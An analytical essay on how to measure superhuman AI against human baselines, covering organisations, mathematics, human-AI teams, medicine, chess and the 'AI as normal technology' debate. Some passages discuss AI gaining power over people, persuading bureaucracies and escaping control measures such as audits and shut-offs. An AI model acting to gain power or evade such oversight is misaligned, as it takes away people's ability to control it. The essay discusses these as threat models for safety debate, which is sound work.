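People who call corporations superintelligent use a lower standard, which only requires outperforming any individual. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations count as intelligent because economists can model them as having preferences and they are powerful at achieving their aims. Corporations often meet that lower standard. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places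 at once, which no individual could do.

The essay on organisations also records an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher, that organisations are less versatile than human beings. A phone manufacturer, for example, is very bad at composing operas. It could hire a composer, but the opera would be only as good as that composer could make it. The objection is weaker against humanity as a whole, which already includes the best composer and the best chemist. In principle, humanity can equal the composite expert at everything if it finds the right person for each task and listens to them.

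#### One very able mind

Hiring more people does not always produce better ideas. AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. If the quality of ideas varies in a similar way to height, a group that keeps only its best idea gains less and less from each new recruit. For men whose heights average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of ten will be about 186 cm on average, the tallest of a hundred about 193 cm and the tallest of a thousand about 198 cm.

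The group must also recognise its best idea. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against tens of thousands of people who chose their moves by vote, and he won. Even if someone in the crowd had found a better move than Kasparov would have on every turn, the crowd would have played it only if enough others voted for it.

But the Einstein example compares him with average physicists, not with physics as an institution, which included him. That institution trained him, published his papers and sent astronomers to test his theory during an eclipse. A comment below AISafety.info's article suggests that sufficiently clever organisation could make many ordinary minds work like one greater mind. Nobody has shown how to do this with people, who forget things and need to sleep, though it may be easier with copies of an AI.

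#### The costs of coordination

Groups also work slowly. *Superintelligence 5* compares ten people searching the internet for a fact with one person who thinks ten times as fast. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the time, while the ten people may finish only slightly sooner than one ordinary person would. Working as a group helps when people can divide the task, but the need to communicate reduces some of the benefit. AISafety.info remarks that no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute.

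How well a whole science scales is less clear. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation because scientists cannot read most of what their colleagues publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. The decline alone does not show which explanation is right. If poor organisation is the cause, an AI that coordinated its copies well could overtake a science without being cleverer than scientists, but if the problems have become harder, they will be harder for AI too.

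#### Mistakes that outsiders can see

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, also denies that corporations are superintelligent. An unsigned comment on AI Impacts' survey gives an argument like his, based on a property called instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to people if they can never find a better way for it to reach its goals. A modern chess engine is close to this relative to a grandmaster, who should assume that a strange move by the engine is good. Companies are nothing like this. A company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake.

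This is good evidence that companies fall well short of the best decisions available to them, but the test is very demanding. A company counts as inefficient if anyone in the world finds an improvement, which amounts to scoring people on the best of billions of attempts. The investors who notice a bad chief executive also form an institution, the stock market. A reply to the comment similarly says that efficiency is relative and a company may simply be less efficient than a market.

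The comparison with corporations shows that outperforming every individual at a valuable task is not new. A large company already does this for some intellectual activities, while Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it for all of them. The comparison gives much weaker support to the hope that people could control a superintelligence as they already control companies. AI Impacts notes that fences and other physical barriers that can contain people are less likely to stop software from spreading. Companies are also slow, and they depend on employees who can refuse an order or report a crime.

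### Mathematics as a human baseline

Comparing AI with an entire science has recently become practical. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls AI superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. An open problem is one that no mathematician has solved, so the human baseline is the whole profession, past and present.

Humanity scores 0% on open problems, because a problem leaves the list once somebody solves it. An AI that solves one has beaten the profession on that problem, but it might still fail on thousands that mathematicians solved long ago. The human baseline in ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite flaw, since the human panel scored 100% because the organisers had removed the tasks the panel failed.

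When AI helps solve an open problem, the significance of the result depends on how hard people had already tried. Some open problems may have had only a few days of anyone's attention, and a competent mathematician with a free month might have solved them. By contrast, mathematicians had worked since 1859 on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with fame and later a million-dollar prize as incentives. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, settled it on 20 November 2026. This is about as strong a result against an institutional baseline as one problem can give.

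Even so, Claude's success drew on the profession it outperformed, because it had learned mathematics from that profession's published work. Alpöge is also a mathematician, so a mathematician using Claude succeeded where generations of mathematicians without it had not.

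## People working with AI, and when they beat the AI alone

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show whether AI has overtaken AI-equipped people. To find out, someone would have to compare Claude working alone with mathematicians who had AI. The result would depend on which AI the mathematicians had, and there are four main possibilities.

People being compared with an AI may have only ordinary software, such as a search engine or a statistics package. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a test of legal research in which lawyers with digital search tools had a median score of 69%, while four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Those lawyers worked in the old way, but one law firm Kahn describes already has AI write the first drafts of its legal memos, which junior lawyers then check.

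People may instead have an older or weaker AI than the one under test. Everyone outside a laboratory is in this position when the laboratory has finished a new model but not yet released it.

The people in a human baseline may also use the AI being tested. For example, researchers can compare doctors who consult GPT-4 with GPT-4 working alone to see whether the doctors make its answers better or worse.

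People may instead have a different AI of equal strength, as when two rival banks buy from different developers. Neither bank can copy the other's answers, so either could lose a particular deal even though their AIs are equally good overall.

### Experts with an AI coder

Some tests mix these versions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human experts at designing experiments in AI research. The researcher, whether human or AI, describes an experiment in words. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The researcher then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on the chip or 120 hours overall.

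The experts had the same AI coder as the models they competed against, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The baseline was demanding in other ways. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and only the best attempt on each task counted, so the baseline combined the best results from a small panel. Each AI model's result was averaged over six attempts per task, which gave the humans a further advantage.

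Claude Opus 5.5 still beat the experts, who needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach equally good results. A result that took them 40 hours on the chip would have taken Opus 5.5 about 17. The size of the lead is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

Nobody tested experts who could also ask Opus 5.5 for advice, though the experts might have contributed something the model lacked. The strongest experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The models also seemed to depend on a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the older Opus 5.0 went from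 slightly ahead of the experts (1.12) to well behind them (0.54). With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts had the scoring rule when they set the baseline.

### Deferral and the price of overriding

Experts who could ask Opus 5.5 what to try next could follow its suggestions. Accepting the AI's answer in place of one's own is called deferral, and people who can defer freely never have to do worse than the AI.

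This argument is valid, but it requires that people have access to the AI under test, or one just as good, and that copying its output takes no extra time or effort. A trader who reads and approves every order will lose to an AI that trades within a millisecond. The argument is also about what people could do, which may be quite different from what they do.

People who always defer to the AI can only match it. To beat it, they must sometimes override it and be right often enough when they do.

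Suppose that an AI and a person each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, and their errors are independent, so the person does equally well on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The AI gets 100 questions wrong, and the person could correct 70 of those errors. But the person is also wrong on 270 of the 900 questions that the AI gets right, and overriding the AI on those would replace right answers with wrong ones.

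| Out of 1,000 questions | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 693 |
| Only the AI right | 270 | 297 |
| Only the person right | 70 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 3 |

If the person catches half of the 70 correctable errors, the pair gains 35 right answers, but it loses one each time the person wrongly overrides the AI. The pair therefore beats the AI alone only if the person wrongly overrides it in fewer than 35 of the 270 cases where only the AI is right, or about 13%.

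With an AI that is right 99% of the time, there are only 7 errors to correct. A person who catches half of them gains 3.5 answers on average, but now has 297 chances to override a correct answer. The person beats the AI alone only by wrongly overriding fewer than 3.5 of those 297 answers, or about 1.2%.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's. Let *c* be the share of correctable errors that the person catches, and *w* the share of cases where only the AI is right but the person overrides it. The pair's accuracy is then *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)*h* − *w* *a*(1 − *h*), which is higher than *a* when

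*w* / *c* < [*h* / (1 − *h*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)].

The right-hand side is the person's odds of being right divided by the AI's odds. When the AI improves from 90% to 99%, its odds rise from 9:1 to 99:1, so the limit on wrong overrides falls to an eleventh of its earlier value. When the two disagree, the person must be about 4 times as likely to override the weaker AI when it is wrong as when it is right, and about 42 times as likely with the stronger AI.

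The possible gain from overriding the AI also shrinks as the AI improves. A person who always knew when to override it could raise the pair's score from 90% to 97% with the weaker AI, but only from 99% to 99.7% with the stronger one.

#### When both make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is generous to the team, because people and AI often find the same questions hard. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied rules that choose between a person's answer and an AI's based on how confident each is. They argue that no such rule can beat the better of the two once their errors are too closely correlated.

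Under their formula for shared errors, the room for improvement disappears quickly as the errors become more correlated. With the AI at 90%, the person at 70% and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the person could correct only about 29 errors per 1,000 questions, compared with 70 with uncorrelated errors. The limit on wrong overrides falls from 13% to about 6%. At a correlation of about 0.5, the person is wrong on every question that the AI gets wrong, so cannot correct any of its errors.

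This helps explain how people might still beat a very accurate AI. They need information the AI lacks, so that they make different errors and can tell when to trust themselves. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient hides how much he drinks can override a diagnosis that assumes he is sober. People could also treat disagreement from a second AI as a warning, but Epoch AI found that two leading models solved the same five FrontierMath problems, which suggests that AIs can be very similar.

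Guo and colleagues also exclude from their result cases in which a person and an AI discuss a problem and reach an answer that neither had at the start. When there are more than two possible answers, knowing that one is wrong doesn't identify the right one. A reader who notices that a proof is wrong may be unable to repair it, but could ask the AI to try again.

### What experiments on people with AI have found

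Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone. To test for it, an experiment has to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

The differences here are effect sizes, which are roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. At least where the AI was stronger, people would on average have done better by deferring to it.

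The average includes two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

In one study from the collection, people working with an AI beat the AI alone at identifying birds but not at spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. If the person's and the AI's errors on the birds were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time, so people got most of the possible benefit.

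Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and the override calculation gives another reason. A person who is more accurate than the AI has more of its errors to correct and fewer of its right answers to overturn, so even fairly careless overriding can improve on the AI's accuracy.

These experiments mostly used AI systems from before ChatGPT, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (0.19), but the difference could have been due to chance.

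Newer evidence shows much the same pattern with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

That second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. They measured how much AI helps people, as safety researchers do when they test whether it would help someone cause harm. Such experiments cannot show whether the people contributed anything. The papers also had to pass peer review, which takes time, so many of the AI systems in them are probably well behind today's.

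Results were better when people and AI divided the work instead of both answering the same question, though few experiments before 2023 had tried this. The better results fit the calculation, because a person who does a separate part of the job doesn't need to guess when the AI is wrong. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the comparison is exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

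Some individual studies do find complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. An ordinary planning algorithm recommended an amount, and in one version a language model revised the recommendation before the person decided. People with both scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the better of two alternatives, which were people with only the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm but no person.

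The order of work can also matter. In a study Kahn reports, beauty advertisements made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks in an online trial. Advertisements that people made and AI then edited did worse than those people made without AI. The researchers did not test advertisements that AI made and people then edited, which is closer to how the law firm works.

### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because researchers have run randomised trials with practising doctors. In an influential early trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave fifty doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only the usual resources.

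Access to GPT-4 made little difference to the doctors' scores. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review of such trials, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so the doctors who had access to it could have gained about 16 points by copying its answers.

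One possible reason is that the doctors did not know how to get good answers from a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this idea with the same cases and scoring. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a colleague. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued both sets of diagnoses.

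This time the AI helped the 70 doctors a good deal. They scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they gave their own view before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group of doctors who used it. Better organisation closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but the doctors still did not outscore it.

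The doctors who answered first scored higher for the diagnosis and next steps on their final answers than on their original ones in 52 cases and lower in 12, so they were fairly good at telling the AI's better suggestions from its worse ones. An AI that repeats a doctor's ideas is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes, and this AI repeated more of the doctor's ideas when it saw them before answering. Its answer then included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first.

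Other trials suggest that the benefit depends on the task and on how much the person already knows. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) tested 68 students. Those with AI chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists.

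The result for specialists is ambiguous. They may have known enough to reach the right answer anyway, or they may have rejected good advice.

#### Should doctors have the last word?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors who use AI, at least for mental tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They relied partly on Goh's trial and the 2024 meta-analysis, according to epocrates' summary of the article, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They made an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

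The American Medical Association disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His doubt may be justified, but it is more about what patients want than what would make them well.

Some of the evidence cited for AI alone doesn't compare it with doctors using AI. epocrates mentions a study in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of difficult cases, while doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset. This shows that o3 beat doctors working without it, but not that doctors using o3 would do worse than o3 alone, which is what Emanuel and his co-authors claim. Goh's trial does make that comparison and found a 16-point gap, but Everett and colleagues later reduced the gap to between 2 and 5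 points by changing how doctors and AI worked together.

Nearly all of these studies also used written cases. A real patient may be confused or embarrassed, and a doctor has to examine them and notice what they leave out. This gives doctors information the AI lacks, which they need to override it well. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and a more accurate one leaves doctors fewer errors to correct. epocrates adds that two of the four authors have commercial interests in medical AI, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but not to reject it.

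If a hospital finds that doctors' overrides of the AI do more harm than good on some task, it can stop asking for them, even if its doctors would never have chosen to defer. The hospital then matches the AI on that task, but its performance is the AI's own, so it would be generous to count this as a success for AI-equipped people.

### Teams with AI at Procter & Gamble

The doctors worked alone, but companies often give hard problems to teams. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested both arrangements in 2024 at Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods. They had 791 employees spend a day developing ideas for new products, packaging or marketing, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. Half of the individuals and about half of the pairs had an AI tool built on GPT-4. Experts who did not know who had used AI then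 rated the proposals.

| | Average quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person with AI raised average quality by only 0.02, but seemed more useful for producing exceptional work. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI were in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from individuals without it. The advantage of pairs with AI over individuals with AI was less certain.

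The experiment could not show complementarity, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not have the AI write proposals alone. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final text. This suggests that AI alone might have done nearly as well, but a person can contribute a great deal by asking good questions and still keep most of the AI's wording.

People with AI were also worse at choosing among their own ideas. Each participant or pair produced five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for random choice. The AI's ideas were good enough that the final proposals were still better. But people need to choose well to override an AI, and this experiment suggests that using AI can weaken that skill.

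### Chess players with engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with AI, and their contribution has ranged from useful to useless. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books* that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

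In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. The entrants included the chess supercomputer Hydra and grandmasters working with computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters but very good at deciding which positions their computers should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer.

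The amateurs could contribute because engines still had weaknesses that people recognised. For instance, engines sometimes misjudged long-term plans whose effects lay beyond the moves they could calculate. People in effect directed the search, and computers carried it out.

Engines then improved until people had almost nothing left to correct. The best engines are now rated several hundred points above the world champion. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent is expected to score about 1%. The gap between engines and people is approximate because their ratings come from separate pools. But when a person that much weaker would choose a different move from the engine's, the engine's move is almost certainly right, so the best policy is to play it every time.

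In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, and almost all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. This is partly because chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a human partner with brilliant ideas could not improve on the results of an engine that never loses. Research and medicine have no such limit within easy reach, so people might remain useful there for longer. Still, the 2005 tournament shows that an advantage over AI alone can be temporary, because results with one generation of engines did little to predict results with the next.

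### How AI changes people who work without it

AI can also change the unaided human baseline. People can learn from AI and then perform better without it, or they can rely on it and lose skills.

The board game Go is the best-known example of people improving by studying AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016, and from 2017 players could study with free engines of superhuman strength. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined more than 100,000 professional games from 1950 to 2021. They used an engine to estimate how many percentage points each move took off the player's chance of winning, compared with the engine's favourite move, and subtracted that number from 100. If the favourite move would give a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the move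 scores 97.

Players' scores rose after superhuman engines arrived, and more games left familiar positions early. Shin and colleagues concluded that AI had helped players make better and more original decisions.

A competitive Go player disputes this in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of a game that usually lasts about 240, and an earlier paper from a related group had found no improvement after move 60. The blogger argues that most opening moves come from memorised sequences in the corners, so players may simply have memorised the engine's favourites. Shin and colleagues had tested for memorisation by checking whether players still did better after the whole board reached a new position. But in one of the blogger's own games, the position was new from move 7, and both players were still following memorised corner sequences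 at move 36.

The criticism is persuasive about understanding, but memorised moves still count in a test of unaided play, because a professional who has learned better openings from an engine can play them without it. How many more games they would win as a result is less clear. The score probably exaggerates the benefit, because a small mistake early in a game can change the engine's estimate by 10 to 20 percentage points while either player could still win. So the unaided baseline in Go has risen, though perhaps not by much.

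Other studies have found losses. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. Doctors there still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one growth of the type that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

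If the drop reflects a loss of skill, it happened remarkably quickly. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the later patients may have been different or the doctors busier. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) provides firmer evidence from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, though it concerns learning a skill rather than keeping one. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

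The experiment suggests that AI's effect on people's unaided skill depends on how they use it. Someone who copies the AI's answer benefits immediately but may learn little. The Go blogger describes an acquaintance who reached the top rank of an online server and credited his improvement to AI, but was playing the engine's moves in every game.

When people lose skill, AI looks more superhuman even if it has not improved. People working with AI also do worse, because they need their own skills to notice its mistakes. In the earlier calculation, where the AI is right 90% of the time, suppose relying on it lowers the person's own accuracy from 70% to 60%. The limit on wrong overrides then falls from 13% to about 8%, and the person will probably also be worse at judging when to override.

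## The argument that the human baseline rises with AI

In the rising-baseline argument, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the human baseline to rise as AI improves. They think each improvement in AI also strengthens the people who use it, so AI cannot pull decisively ahead of them. A decisive lead is one so large that whoever holds it could prevail over everyone else despite their tools and institutions. The baseline would instead fall as AI improves if people lost skills by relying on it.

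In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a general view of AI and do not number the steps of this argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. What matters about AI is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and not intelligence.
2. People owe their power to tools, knowledge and institutions more than to biology.
3. AI is another such tool, so its users become more powerful when it improves.
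4. Except in tasks that need great speed, AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI.
5. In many important tasks, people are already near the limit set by irreducible error, which is the error that remains even for the best possible judge because the outcome is partly chance.

If all this is right, no decisive gap will open, and AI will be easier to control than many people fear.

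The argument depends most on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not in any useful sense "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". Their reason is that people can use tools and make other intelligences part of their own intelligence.

If the human baseline rises with AI, people may have a better chance of keeping AI under control. The usual fear is that AI will gain power as it becomes more capable, and that people will then be unable to stop it. Those who worry most about superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much less from alignment and would instead keep capable AI from gaining power, with measures such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. Such measures are more likely to work if the people running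 them are as capable as the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although a decisive gap in capability might be most dangerous in war.

### Earlier versions

François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. He therefore doubted that a single machine could become vastly more intelligent by improving its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that brains still matter a great deal, because human brains work far better than other primates' brains in a huge range of surroundings, including the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for.

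Two later versions of the argument, both from 2022, compared AI directly with people who have AI. Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, suggested that AI agents pursuing their own goals might not be radically superior to people combined with machines that have no goals. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people with AI tools built for short tasks could compete with an AI that makes long-term plans. They thought long-term planning brings limited benefits because the world is so unpredictable.

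In both versions, people use a different kind of AI from the one they compete with, so they cannot keep up just by copying their own AI's answers. In their sentence about intelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor do not specify which AI people have.

### Power and intelligence

Power is a sensible concern if the question is who controls whom. A brilliant prisoner usually has less power than a dull prison governor. But intelligence can help people gain power, so it is hard to ignore intelligence completely.

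The AI Futures Project made this objection in its 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein has no meaningful answer, but argues that Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and that anyone who ignored this would make terrible predictions about both. It expects some future AI to be so far ahead of people that disputes about how to measure intelligence will hardly matter.

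The reply also cites a 2017 spoof paper that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that size has many dimensions, so it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. Another is that a person standing on a train is, in some sense, larger than the train. Despite these arguments, a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person.

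The joke is a good reply to the idea that nobody can compare intelligence across different kinds of minds. It is a weaker reply to the point about power, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. Both sides expect very capable AI but disagree about whether it could turn capability into power. The AI Futures Project thinks a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to overcome obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on many such obstacles. These consist largely of people, so the argument depends partly on how well AI can persuade them.

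### What people owe to their tools

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can change the planet's climate. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says that a time traveller from the ancient past would find us superintelligent.

This comparison shows that tools and knowledge matter a great deal, but not how much brains matter, because both groups have nearly the same brains. Measuring that would require giving the same tools to different brains. Chimpanzees have lived in human cities for generations without learning to operate complex technology such as railways. A better brain therefore makes a large difference to what can be done with tools, and an AI that used tools better than people do could gain more from them.

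AI systems can also organise. Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk by E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. If organisation can make people so much more capable, it may do the same for AI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. A small example is ProofCouncil, which solved two more research problems than the model it runs on. Bratton and his co-authors also expect people to live and work within these networks, but the networks could come to depend less and less on people.

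Human institutions therefore protect people only if humans continue to control them. Narayanan agrees, and thinks keeping that control will take policy and political effort. In his view, a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, even if the AI were aligned.

### Whether users share every gain

Narayanan thinks office workers will come to resemble crane operators, with machines doing the heavy mental work and people in control. A crane needs an operator, so a stronger crane lets its operator lift more. Narayanan also compares the change to the move from rowing boats to steering ships, in which engines took over the physical work and the crew specialised in deciding where to go and how to get there.

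Critics doubt that AI will remain this kind of tool. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is deeply wrong to view AI as merely a new tool, particularly one that people can control without technical breakthroughs. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people turned to work that used their brains when machines replaced muscle, but that it is much less clear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains as well.

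Narayanan answers that people will decide what to do and judge whether it worked. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. AI is speeding up that third, but not the work of finding out what customers need or taking responsibility for the finished product.

Engineers who use AI for coding still do the deciding and checking themselves, which is good news for their jobs but limits how much they gain from AI. Suppose a project takes an engineer 30 hours, including 10 hours of coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 21 hours. Even instant coding would leave 20 hours of work, making the engineer at most 1.5 times as fast. An AI that did the whole project ten times faster than the engineer would finish in 3 hours, which the engineer could match only by handing over the deciding and checking too.

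Users can therefore share all of AI's gains only if they let it do everything it does better or faster than they do. Users who keep some of that work have more control but may fall behind competitors who hand it all over. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who must approve everything an AI does either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer lighter oversight, such as monitoring that alerts a person only when something unusual happens. This reduces the burden of control, though somebody still has to decide what counts as unusual.

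They also accept that the comparison with ordinary tools could fail altogether. In November 2025 they and three of the *AI 2027* writers published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which discusses "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such AI could do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. When weaker AI automates a task, the people who did it can probably move to another, but strong AGI would be better than people at that too.

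Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, things would not be normal. They do not expect this, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would probably start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. The claim that AI strengthens its users as other tools do is therefore a forecast about the next few decades, and calling AI a tool does not guarantee it. Even if the forecast is right, AI helps only people who can get it, can trust it and have time to use it.

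### How close people are to the limit

Narayanan uses the weather to explain irreducible error. The atmosphere is chaotic, so not even a superintelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of other tasks have similar limits, and that people have already more or less reached them. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that they expected these limits to keep AI from surpassing people at forecasting political events and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

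The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the human level. It compares doing so to learning that the fastest person runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. The best human forecasters have also kept improving. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than earlier experts, and later forecasters gained from working in teams and using better software. A limit set at the best performance of 1980 would therefore have been too low. The group adds that evolution put no particular pressure on people to do well in forecasting contests, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if human brains were as good at forecasting as possible.

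Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that this objection misses their point, since they do not think biology sets the limits of human ability. They never suggested that a hunter from the African savanna could predict elections. They also think irreducible error depends on the available data, so better polling can reduce it.

Suppose, for example, that the favourite in every election appears to have a 70% chance of winning, and nobody can tell the safe favourites from the weak ones. A forecaster who always picks the favourite will be wrong 30% of the time, and greater intelligence will not help. Then suppose a better poll reveals that half the favourites are certain to win and the rest have a 40% chance. Forecasters can now pick the opponents of the weak favourites, which lowers their error rate to 20%.

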